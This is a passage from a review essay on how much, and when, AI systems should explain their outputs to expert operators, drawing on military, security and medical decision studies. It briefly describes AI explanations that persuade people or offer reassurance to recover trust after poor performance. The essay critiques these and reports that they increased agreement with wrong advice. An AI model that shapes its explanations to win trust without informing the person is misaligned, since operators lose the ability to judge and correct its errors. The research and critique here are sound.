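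Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, followed this up with a base-defence task in which 53 students chose between two plans. The agent's preferred plan was right in five of every eight cases, so someone who always agreed would have scored 62.5%. The plainest display showed goals and reasoning, a fuller one added projected outcomes, and the fullest added uncertainty. Correct choices rose with transparency without an increase in measured workload. Responses took a few seconds longer, probably because the students had more to read.

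Every display included the agent's reasoning, so this study doesn't show what the reasoning contributed. It is evidence for adding predictions and doubts to the reasons. The extra seconds might also matter more to an operator with a dozen vehicles than they did to a student making one decision.

Showing uncertainty was less useful in a study of a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while following the robot through its display. The 2018 review doesn't specify whether they were students or soldiers. They predicted the robot's future state better when the display included projections, but adding uncertainty didn't improve their predictions further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies of displays based on the model, found that trust rose with transparency, but no further once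 the display included uncertainty. A review by Adella Bhaskara for Australia's defence science agency also concluded that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

In one experiment, participants guided a convoy while RoboLeader, another of the laboratory's agents, recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. According to the 2018 review, seeing the reason made people less complacent and improved their route choices without increasing the workload they reported. But people who also saw the age of the information did about as badly as those who saw no reason.

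The review attributes this to ambiguity, which seems right. After an hour, the fog might have lifted or thickened. Experts often need to know how old a source is, but these participants had little other information to help them interpret its age. In a follow-up experiment, where people had information about both routes, showing the reasoning made less difference overall, and its effect depended on how prone they said they were to complacency.

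### Two hundred missions each

The most detailed results come from the University of Western Australia. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 undergraduates who were new to the task and about 20 years old on average. Each completed 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high.

In every mission, the student chose between two unmanned vehicles. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores were better. Percentages showed how much each score mattered. The map had four symbols for conditions such as rain. One to three of these lay on a vehicle's path and changed one of its scores. A program called the Recommender named one vehicle as Plan A. The student had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and then learned which was right.

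With low transparency, the display showed how heavily the Recommender had weighted each score. With high transparency, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender had rated better on each score. Bar graphs showed the scores it had calculated, the conditions it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each condition.

The Recommender's advice was right in 75% of missions. In the others, it had missed a relevant condition, misjudged a condition's effect, or both. Suppose vehicle 1 starts with a score of 20 and vehicle 2 with 24, and the lower score is better. Rain on vehicle 1's path adds 8, which raises its true score to 28 and makes vehicle 2 the better choice. If the Recommender misses the rain, it recommends vehicle 1 and displays a bar of 20 with no rain symbol above it. A student who compares the bar with the map can see that the rain is missing.

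In a tenth of the missions where the Recommender was right, it had made an error too small to change the answer, so finding an error wasn't enough reason to reject its advice. The students had to work out whether an error mattered, as an expert would.

About half of them, 67, also received confidence information. The other 64 did not.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, without confidence information | 85% | 91% |
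| Right advice accepted, with confidence information | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected, without confidence information | 72% | 73% |
| Wrong advice rejected, with confidence information | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision, without confidence information | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Time per correct decision, with confidence information | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |

For the group without confidence information, these rates give about 82 correct decisions in 100 with low transparency and 87 with high transparency. A student who always agreed with the advice would have got 75. Nearly all of the improvement from low to high transparency came from accepting correct advice more often.

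With higher transparency, the students also made correct decisions faster overall, although the difference was not statistically significant in the group with confidence information. They reported slightly less workload, 4.2 compared with 4.5 on a ten-point scale. So the drawback that Chen and colleagues had expected did not appear.

The same students completed 20 practice missions without advice before the main experiment, which allows another rough comparison. Those in the group without confidence information got 84% right and took about 14 seconds per correct decision. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's figures therefore suggest that low-transparency advice saved the students time without making them more accurate than they had been alone. Advice that showed its reasoning may have improved both speed and accuracy, although some of the gain could have come from practice.

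### Why confidence information made no overall difference

The Recommender labeled its advice with either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was right exactly that often. Even so, this information had no overall effect on the students' accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, or on how usable they found the system.

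The students relied on the Recommender less when its confidence was lower, but they didn't get better at telling right advice from wrong. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its right advice, rejected 64% of its wrong advice, and took 10.3 seconds to make a correct decision. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of its right advice, rejected 74% of its wrong advice, and took 12.0 seconds.

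The effects roughly cancelled out because half of the missions had each label. In the highly confident missions, agreeing every time would have been correct 90% of the time, and the students were correct about 88% of the time. In the somewhat confident missions, their extra caution led them to reject some wrong advice, but also some right advice.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had thought that low confidence might prompt people to check the system's reasoning when they most needed to. If so, high transparency should have helped more with confidence information than without it, but it didn't. Perhaps the students had enough time to check every mission. The researchers suggest that confidence information may be more useful to someone doing other tasks at the same time. An earlier test with pilots found that confidence information helped, but the low-confidence advice in that test was right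 only a quarter of the time, so rejecting it was a good rule.

### People also agree more

The main objection to always showing the reasoning is that it may persuade people as well as inform them. In the 2024 experiment, higher transparency made the students more inclined to agree with the Recommender. They also became better at judging its advice, so it helps to consider the two effects separately.

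Signal detection theory does this with two measures. *Sensitivity*, d′, is how well people tell right advice from wrong. *Bias*, c, is their inclination to agree regardless, and a negative value means that they lean towards agreement. If H is the share of right advice that people accept and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the group without confidence information, H rose from 0.85 to 0.91 and F barely moved, from 0.28 to 0.27. Sensitivity therefore rose from about 1.6 to 2.0, and bias went from −0.23 to −0.36. (The paper calculates both measures for each student and then averages them, which gives 1.79 and 2.18 for sensitivity and −0.23 and −0.40 for bias.)

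The students benefited almost entirely by accepting more of the right advice. If they had gained as much sensitivity without leaning further towards agreement, they would have accepted about 89% of the right advice and rejected 77% of the wrong advice.

This wasn't irrational, because the advice was right three times out of four and the students' balance gave slightly more correct decisions than the alternative would have, 86.5% against 85.8%. The alternative would be clearly better where accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, as it would in choosing a target for a weapon.

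Related studies show much the same pattern. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues on managing several unmanned vehicles. With more transparency, people agreed with the system more and rejected its wrong advice less. Worse still, they became less able to tell right advice from wrong.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) told participants beforehand how reliable the system was. Participants with high transparency accepted 94% of the right advice, compared with 88% for those with medium transparency, but they rejected no more of the wrong advice overall. With high transparency, participants rejected a smaller share of the wrong advice when the system was more reliable. They may have checked the display less closely because they expected the advice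 to be right.

The same university group has since published less favourable results. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which the advice was right 80% of the time. In both, students accepted more right advice when the display always showed the fuller reasoning, but their overall sensitivity did not improve significantly. When the researchers combined these results with four of their earlier experiments, more transparency on average raised acceptance of right advice, sensitivity, trust and agreement, and made decisions faster. It did not improve rejection of wrong advice.

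By Chen and colleagues' standard, these displays have achieved half their aim. The results were better in the earlier Army experiment by Mercado and colleagues, where students were also better at rejecting wrong advice. The rise in trust in the 2024 experiment is harder to judge, because trust rose from 2.4 to 2.6 on a five-point scale even though the Recommender was equally reliable with either display. Both figures are below the midpoint, so the students did not trust it blindly.

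Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), also from Western Australia, the system told participants to take their time and check the display when they showed signs of inappropriate trust. Higher transparency again improved accuracy, but the instruction did not improve it further.

### When the answer is already on the screen

The 2024 display may have helped by doing arithmetic for the students, which has little to do with understanding an AI system. Everything they needed to solve a mission was already on the screen, but with low transparency they had to find the relevant symbols and adjust the scores themselves. The high-transparency display showed these calculations already done by the Recommender.

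When the Recommender was right, a student could check its sums faster than she could do her own, and accept the advice more confidently. When it was wrong, its sums were wrong too. The bar graph might outline the worse vehicle in green and the table might label it "better", so she had to go back to the map and work out the answer much as she would have with low transparency. This would explain why people accepted more right advice and decided faster, but didn't reject more wrong advice.

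An experiment in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this explanation. Participants received different amounts of additional information, with and without a recommendation. More information generally made decisions faster and reduced perceived workload, but it significantly improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. If the display were useful only as a calculator, it should have improved accuracy without the recommendation too. People may find it easier to check a proposed answer against the facts than to work out their own.

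Participants who received a recommendation made better decisions overall, but they looked less critically at the system's information and were worse at telling whether it was accurate. That is a serious weakness in a display meant mainly to help an expert catch unsuspected errors.

Large, changing data make checking even harder. A student could catch the missing rain because it was on the map and no mission had more than three relevant conditions. The analyst looking at an EPSS score can't see the data behind it. If a list of the main reasons were always shown with each score, she couldn't check most of them, so the list might well make her agree more often without helping her find mistakes. It would be more useful if it also showed facts she could verify, such as whether her organisation runs the affected version.

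Real operators differ from students too, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that tests with experts in more realistic simulations have generally favoured transparency. Experts can draw on facts that aren't on the screen. They also have time to learn a display, which seems to matter. In the second 2025 experiment, the fuller display made no detectable difference to students who used it in their first block of 50 missions. Among students in their third and last block, those with the fuller display were better at judging the advice and decided faster than those with the plainer one.

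This comparison is between different students in fairly small groups, so it is only suggestive. In the first 2025 experiment the plain and full displays alternated at random, and Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that this kept students from settling into a way of using the fuller one. If they are right, that favours showing the reasoning every time. An expert who works with the same display for months might learn to spot a missing condition at a glance, or she might stop looking at the display. A two-hour experiment can't show which is more likely.

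## Explaining only on some occasions, at the expert's request or on the system's judgement

A display that always shows its reasoning takes some of the expert's attention with every output, including the many that are right. This adds up quickly when the data is large and changing. The vFeed figures for April, an exceptional month, average about 1,600 modified vulnerability records a day. If each change came with a one-minute explanation, an analyst would take about 27 hours to read one day's explanations.

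Because experts have limited attention, some designers would explain only a few outputs. They disagree about whether the expert or the system should decide when to explain. The expert knows what puzzles her and how busy she is, but the system can examine every output, including those she would never think to question.

### Leaving the choice to the expert

Explanation on request dates back to MYCIN, which displayed its rules only when a physician typed WHY or HOW. Mor Vered, Piers Howe and three colleagues at the University of Melbourne presented a more recent version, which they call demand-driven transparency, at the same OzCHI workshop where AIM's designers presented their narratives. They tested it on 36 undergraduate and graduate students, who needed no prior knowledge of the task. The students used unmanned vehicles to watch over assets on land and at sea. In each scenario, a planning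 agent recommended two plans, and the student had to choose the better one or decide that neither was good enough.

Tabs on the screen showed the facts the agent had taken in, its inferences from them, and its predictions with their uncertainty. This division is much like the SAT model's. In one version of the experiment, students opened whatever they wanted to see, while in the other they had to go through the information in a fixed order for every decision.

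| | On demand | Fixed order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 55.0% | 50.6% | 0.31 |
| Response time | 55.5 | 65.0 | 0.04 |
| Trust | 4.04 | 3.66 | 0.01 |
| Usability | 2.23 | 2.13 | 0.25 |

(A p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The paper labels response time as a percentage, which is probably a slip.)

Students who chose for themselves responded about 15% faster and trusted the agent more. Vered and her co-authors also write that performance improved and that students found the system much easier to use, but chance could easily account for both differences. Individual scores varied so widely that a test of this size could have missed a real effect on performance in either direction.

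The fixed order is also a rather weak comparison for explanation on demand. The displays in the Army and Western Australian experiments showed the reasoning on the screen, where students could glance at it or ignore it without having to step through it. Some of the time saved by explaining on demand may be time that the fixed order wasted. The experiment also doesn't show that students asked at the right moments. To learn that, we would need to know whether the students who chose a bad plan had skipped the tab that would have revealed the problem.

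*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), the journal version, concludes a little more carefully that explanation on demand improved trust while maintaining, "and at times improving", performance and usability. The university's record of the article shows that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group helped to fund the research. Some of AIM's designers worked there, so the same organisation was supporting work on two quite different answers to the problem.

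Explaining only on request saves time, but a better argument for it is that the expert's question specifies which comparison to explain, such as today's score with yesterday's. Otherwise the system would have to guess. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues doubt that an algorithm can easily anticipate when an explanation will be relevant, and suggest that designers might avoid the problem by letting users ask.

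### Why the expert may not ask

An expert will ask for an explanation only if they suspect it would be worth having. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) apply Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's psychological theory of information seeking to this decision. In the theory, people want information if they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding, though they can misjudge all three.

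The system is usually right, so the security analyst might not ask about a low score. After months of using it, she might believe she already knows how it works. She might also prefer not to hear about the weaknesses of a forecast she has already passed on to her managers. Beretta and Rinzivillo also describe the opposite mistake. Someone who receives a bad forecast may keep asking why because she believes that understanding it will help her change the outcome, when the causes are outside her control.

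Their position paper reports no new data. Some evidence comes from an experiment that went wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, and had assumed that people would read them. Their paid online participants used records of grades, family background and debts to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. None reported a job that made them an expert in student support.

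For each of 15 cases, participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again. The AI was right about 73% of the time. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which facts had influenced it most, through highlighting, a bar chart or a written description.

When the AI agreed with their first choice, participants took 54% as long to make their second choice as when it disagreed. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. Spillner and her co-authors also hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow it. However, the AI had agreed with all of them on that case, it was the easiest case in the set, and the researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well.

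Skimming did no obvious harm in this task. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, presumably because people spent longer on harder cases. Overall, participants improved from 65.5% to 72.3% correct, about what the AI would have scored alone.

Still, these people had the explanation in front of them. If they had had to ask for it, they would probably have seen even fewer explanations of suggestions they agreed with. Missing an explanation is most dangerous when the expert and the system make the same mistake. If an analyst believes a flaw is harmless and the system gives it a low score, she has no reason to ask, and the agreement may make her surer. Experts with real responsibilities might read more carefully than paid volunteers, but they also tend to have firmer first opinions.

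Even an expert with a doubt may have no time to raise it. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* that explicit requests are often impractical in emergencies and military operations, where people are already overloaded. These are the main reasons for letting the system choose when to explain, but it then needs a way to judge which explanations are worth the expert's time.

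### What an explanation is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it. For someone short of time, the time spent reading also matters, and some mistakes are more serious than others. The illustrative example below therefore measures both reading time and the harm from mistakes in minutes.

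Without an explanation, an analyst accepts every output. Reading an explanation takes her 1 minute. It enables her to catch 40% of wrong outputs, each of which would have cost her team 60 minutes. It also leads her to reject 2% of right outputs, at a cost of 20 minutes each. If the system is right with probability p, the average gain from explaining an output, in minutes, is

gain = (1 − p) × 0.40 × 60 − p × 0.02 × 20 − 1 = 23 − 24.4p

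| Accuracy of the system | Saved by catching errors | Lost by rejecting right outputs | Reading time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.60 | 0.34 | 1 | +2.26 |
| 90% | 2.40 | 0.36 | 1 | +1.04 |
| 98% | 0.48 | 0.39 | 1 | −0.91 |

An explanation helps the analyst when accuracy is below about 94% and leaves her worse off when it is higher.

A system's accuracy usually varies from one kind of case to another, so choosing which outputs to explain can beat a fixed rule. Suppose the analyst receives 100 outputs a day. Half are of a kind the system gets right 98% of the time, and half are of a kind it gets right 82% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 90%. Explaining all 100 saves her 104 minutes a day. Explaining only the less reliable half saves 150 minutes, because she no longer reads explanations of outputs that are nearly always right.

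The most doubtful assumption is that explanations help this analyst catch 40% of errors. In most of the Western Australian experiments, students who saw more of the reasoning were hardly more likely to reject wrong advice. If explanations helped the analyst catch only 10% of errors, the break-even accuracy would fall from 94% to 78%. If they didn't help catch any, explaining would waste the analyst's time at any accuracy.

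The 2% may be wrong in the other direction, since explanations can make people accept right advice more often, not less. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants accepted 74.6% of the right advice when it came with an explanation and 69.9% when it didn't. They rejected wrong advice about as often either way. Mishra and her co-authors caution that this is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If a system is right 90% of the time and each rejected right output loses the example's 20 minutes, the extra acceptances would save about 0.85 minutes per output. That would nearly offset the minute spent reading the explanation, even if nobody caught an error.

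The analyst in the example can't gain in this way because she already accepts everything. Whether an explanation is worth showing therefore depends on the person's habits as well as the system's accuracy. It also depends on what the person knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment on detecting deceptive text, in which people judged rather poorly without explanations. An expert who already judges well has less to gain, unless the explanation contains something she doesn't know.

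### Conditions that trigger an explanation

Most of these quantities aren't available to the system for a given output, so its designers have to choose triggers, which are conditions the system can detect that suggest an explanation will be worth reading.

The obvious rule is for the system to explain outputs in which it has low confidence, which would mean below 94% with the figures above. This rule misses mistakes the system makes with high confidence. It also identifies outputs that need checking without making them easier to check, and accurate confidence labels brought no overall gain in the 200-mission experiment.

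When the stakes are higher, a system must be more accurate before it can skip explanations. If an undetected error wasted 600 minutes instead of 60, explaining would be worthwhile unless the system was more than 99.4% accurate, so it should explain nearly everything. However, a system such as EPSS has no information about the stakes. To trigger explanations when the stakes are high, it would need a list of the organisation's critical machines, which someone would have to keep up to date.

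An unexpected action is another common trigger. Mueller and colleagues observe that people often don't need explanations until something surprises them. The vehicle that AIM turned into a communications relay is an example. To detect surprise, the system must estimate what she expected. It could use a simple rule, such as explaining whenever it reassigns a vehicle that she hasn't looked at recently. *Less or More* (2025), a study of very short explanations for small devices, suggests the more ambitious approach of using a person's past interactions to predict when she will be confused or unsure.

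But an operator's surprise at an output is a poor indication that the output is wrong. A trigger based on a model of the operator's expectations would have missed the aircraft whose estimated arrival time didn't account for a storm.

#### When the output changes

There is better evidence for explaining a changed output. The claim that explanations matter only at critical points comes from the diagnosis experiments in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021). The two experiments had 80 and 113 participants, all undergraduates who played patients, and included no physicians.

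In the first experiment, each student consulted a simulated system called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of the symptoms. The patient improved briefly and then got worse, and after more tests MediBot changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. Each week, one group saw a chart of how likely each disease was, with a written explanation. Another group received a tutorial at the start warning that MediBot begins with the most likely diagnosis and sometimes has to correct itself. A control group received neither.

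The weekly explanations made the most difference around the change of diagnosis, when they largely prevented the drop in satisfaction that the other groups reported. The tutorial had described this situation but did little to reduce its effect.

The second experiment compared kinds of weekly explanation. While the diagnosis was in doubt, students who saw charts or examples of past cases were more satisfied than those who saw only a written rationale or no explanation. The groups hardly differed before that, and they didn't differ at all after MediBot found the right diagnosis. Trust followed a similar pattern in this experiment, but in the first one the effect of explanations on trust did not vary significantly from week to week.

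Alam and Mueller conclude that developers should put more effort into explanations when a diagnosis is changing, and perhaps leave them out at other times. An unnecessary explanation can distract people and may make them wonder what they have misunderstood. This advice seems sensible, but the experiments measured how the students felt and gave them no chance to reject a diagnosis. Explanations kept them satisfied with a system that was wrong for several weeks. That was reasonable here because MediBot had made the best judgement it could from the symptoms, but a chart might reassure patients just as well if the system had reasoned badly.

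The EPSS update shows how a designer might apply the trigger and where it could fail. A rule to explain any score that doubled overnight would have applied to both flaws on 15 June. But if the new model had raised thousands of scores that much at once, the same rule would have produced thousands of explanations, when a single notice about version 5 would have been more useful. The rule would also miss gradual changes, such as a score that rose by 20% a day and was about six times as high after ten days.

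#### When the expert disagrees

Disagreement between the expert and the system is the trigger for explanation with the most direct support from domain experts. Sleep technicians sort overnight recordings into stages of sleep, one short stretch at a time. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* describes how technicians used explanations from an AI system that does the same task. When the system agreed with them, they saw that it had marked the same regions they considered important, and moved on with confidence. When it disagreed, the explanations showed them why. One technician said that without the explanations, he or she might have concluded that the AI wasn't accurate enough. Instead, the technician went back to the recording to check for a good enough reason to overrule it.

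A designer would hope for this result, since the explanation led an expert to look at the evidence again. But these are the technicians' impressions, and an explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI who saw the written explanations, the two figures were nearly the same, at 77% and 73%.

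So disagreement gets people to read an explanation, but doesn't ensure that they judge it well. To detect disagreement, the system needs the expert's judgement, which usually means asking for it before showing its own. Like explaining on request, explaining on disagreement fails when the expert and the system reach the same wrong answer.

#### When the expert has attention to spare

A system might also wait until the expert can take in an explanation. Fernando and colleagues propose using an operator's brain activity, heart signals and eye movements to estimate when she can. If the signals suggested a heavy workload, the system would give only a brief summary. If her arousal spiked after the system acted, it would offer a clarification before she asked. When she was calm and had time, it could give more detail.

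Nobody has yet tested this framework as a whole. One problem is that the operator is often busiest when the situation is changing fastest, which is also when she is most likely to need an explanation. A rule based only on her workload would leave her uninformed at the worst time. In the earlier example, if a minute of reading while she is busy counted as five ordinary minutes, the break-even accuracy would fall from 94% to about 78%, but an unreliable output would still be worth explaining.

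The other problem is that the framework adjusts explanations to maintain trust. When the AI performs badly, one of its rules is to give "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust". A correction or a fallback would be useful, but reassurance would only encourage over-reliance.

Badly chosen triggers can also be worse than leaving explanations always on. Participants in the *Less or More* study wanted the AI to be as transparent as possible, and they preferred always-on explanations to adaptive ones that appeared inefficiently. People don't always prefer the explanations that help them decide, but an expert who finds the triggers erratic may well turn them off.

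### Learning from past decisions when to explain

Designers can have software learn when to show an explanation from records of earlier decisions, instead of writing triggers by hand. For each case, the records would contain the facts available at the time, whether the expert saw an explanation, and whether her decision turned out to be right. The software uses these records to estimate how likely she is to decide a new case correctly with an explanation and without one. It shows the explanation if the expected improvement is worth the time. If she can read only 20 explanations a day, the designers can set the minimum improvement so that about 20 cases a day exceed it.

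The estimate is harder to make than it looks because experts don't ask for explanations at random. In the invented records below, they mostly asked about hard cases.

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 9 of 10 right | 81 of 90 right |
| Hard cases | 63 of 90 right | 6 of 10 right |
| All cases | 72 of 100 right | 87 of 100 right |

Explanations raised accuracy in hard cases from 60% to 70% and made no difference in easy cases, where accuracy was 90% either way. But when all cases are pooled, accuracy was 72% with explanations and 87% without, so a policy that learned from the totals would stop explaining altogether.

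One correction gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to end up in their column. Experts asked for explanations in only a tenth of the easy cases, so each explained easy case counts ten times. They asked in nine tenths of the hard cases, so each explained hard case counts 1.11 times. Weighting the unexplained cases in the same way gives an accuracy of 80% with explanations and 75% without, which is the right comparison for an even mix of easy and hard cases. The method needs some cases of every kind in both columns. It also assumes that the records include whatever made the experts ask, and they may not include an expert's hunch.

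*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) compares a learned policy of this general type with people's own requests, which makes it a fairly direct test of whether the system or the person should choose when to give support. The experiment tested both arrangements with a low and a high budget for support, which included advice from an AI. The learned policy was more beneficial whenever people followed the advice, and their reported trust in the system broadly matched how often they did so.

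The condition about following the advice matters because a person who ignores the advice gets no benefit from it, even if the policy shows it in the right cases. Domain experts may have more reason than most to ignore it, because they know things that the system doesn't. The experiment is also about when to show advice, and explanations are harder to schedule because they help only if the expert reads them and draws the right conclusion.

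A learned policy could determine what to explain as well as when. In one of the experiments reanalysed in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, people classified the sentiment of a text. An adaptive version of the system sometimes explained only the label the AI rated more likely and sometimes explained both labels.

Changing data is especially hard for learned policies. A policy trained on a year of decisions about EPSS version 4 would have had little relevant experience on the day version 5 arrived. Results also come in slowly. An EPSS forecast covers 30 days, so no one can tell from the records whether a decision to wait was right until that period ends, and even then it may be unclear. And once a policy stops explaining some type of case, it gathers no more evidence about whether explanations would help there.

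### When silence becomes a sign of safety

If a system explains only the outputs that meet its triggers, the expert will learn that explanations come with doubtful, surprising or important outputs. She will then assume that an output without an explanation is safe, even though nobody meant to tell her that.

That conclusion depends on how reliable the triggers are. Suppose the system in the worked example reports 98% confidence in a group of outputs but is right only 85% of the time. It gives no explanation because it estimates that explaining would waste 0.91 minutes per output. At its true accuracy, each explanation would have saved 2.26 minutes. Over 100 such outputs a day, the analyst's team loses almost four hours.

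The calculation assumes that she accepts every unexplained output, and the lack of an explanation can itself lead her to do so. Suppose that, if the system never explained anything, she would stay alert enough to catch 10% of errors at a glance. At 85% accuracy, this would save her 0.9 minutes per output, so she would lose only 1.36 minutes from the lack of explanations. If she learns to treat a missing explanation as a sign of safety and stops looking, she loses the full 2.26 minutes.

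This failure is hard to notice because the mistaken confidence both lets errors through and removes the explanations that might have exposed them. An always-on display avoids this problem. If the planner misses the rain, the rain is missing from the screen every time, however confident the planner is. Explanation on request largely avoids it too, because an output lacks an explanation only when the expert hasn't asked for one.

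Silence is even harder to interpret if the system also holds back explanations when the expert is busy. She can't tell whether nothing triggered an explanation or the system judged that she had no time to read one. The designer could easily fix this by adding a small mark to the output when an explanation is waiting. A similar mark could show that the system couldn't run its checks, for instance because a data feed was down.

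It is also easy to keep a request button on every output, but an analyst who assumes that an output without an explanation is safe is unlikely to press it. Explaining a few of these outputs at random would be more reliable. If the system is 98% accurate, each random explanation loses the analyst 0.91 minutes, so 100 of them lose her about an hour and a half. Among those 100, she would expect to catch about one error if the accuracy is 98% and about six if it is 85%, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Random explanations would also give a learned policy evidence about the cases it has stopped explaining.

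At five a day, though, 100 checks would take her 20 working days, and the developers might replace the model before she finished. Where outcomes become known anyway, her team can compare them with the system's reported confidence, which takes none of her attention while she is deciding. For EPSS, that comparison also has to wait until the 30 days have passed. Until one of these checks is complete, it is probably safer after a model update to explain more outputs than the triggers require.

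## Showing evidence instead of arguing for an answer

An AI system's explanation usually defends an answer the system has already chosen, however often it explains itself. Some researchers think this is the real mistake. Software can produce reasons for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, so an expert who finds the reasons convincing may have learned very little about whether the answer is right.

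Suppose a security analyst arrives at work to find that a finance server sent 40 gigabytes overnight to an internet address her company had never used. Her monitoring system, which processes millions of connections a day, labels the transfer "probable data theft". It gives three reasons: the address is new, the transfer happened at 02:00, and the files included payroll records. All three are true, but they would also be true if the company had moved its nightly backup to a new provider.

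Persuasive reasons could still help her if she tends to reject good advice. Suppose each decision is a choice between two answers, the system is right with probability p, and she accepts a share r of its answers whether or not they are right. Her share of correct decisions is then

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

If the system is right 70% of the time, persuading an expert to accept 90% of its answers instead of 60% raises her accuracy from 54% to 66%. On a type of case the system gets right only 40% of the time, the same persuasion lowers her accuracy from 48% to 42%.

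Miller (2023) points out in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the analyst has to judge both what happened on the server and whether the system's reasoning is sound. An explanation of the label helps mainly with the second judgement, and it may fix her attention on theft. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A system that justifies its own answer typically leaves out such evidence.

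### Persuasive explanations from language models

This objection is more pressing because language models write such reasons fluently. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how such explanations affected the decisions of 320 non-expert online participants. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half whether a secondary-school student would pass a course.

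The language model GPT-4o made a prediction for each case and was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. Three other groups also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told the model to write in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

Marusich and her co-authors expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). The explanations did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). Neutral explanations increased this most clearly, while extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone. Toning down the language is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, since even neutral explanations made people agree more.

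People agreed more often with the system, which was usually right, but their accuracy didn't rise. An unplanned analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. In another unplanned analysis, people took longest to decide when the explanation was extremely persuasive, though their times varied widely. These times leave out much of the reading, because timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word.

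### Committing to a judgement first

One alternative is for the analyst to decide what happened before she sees the system's label. The system first shows her only the facts of the transfer and prompts her to say what she thinks happened. She notices that the account behind it normally runs backups, so she chooses "backup". The system shows her its own label, "probable data theft", and its reasons only after she answers. She can then compare those reasons with her own, and she knows that something needs checking because the two labels disagree.

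Medicine and aviation already used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick, habitual judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea, called *cognitive forcing*, to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

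Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. In the first, they had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The figures below are for finding the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
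|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, cases where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the cases the AI got wrong. Forcing also brought no overall gain, apparently because people lost about as much when the advice was right as they gained when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, the averages imply that people given right advice were correct about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing.

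The main results combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of committing to an answer first. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people still switched to wrong answers after choosing first.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the designs that worked best, though the evidence for this is limited. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but said they would like to use them almost as much as the others (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale, not a significant difference). People who liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, but this may partly be because people who trust a system both like it and follow it. Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't.

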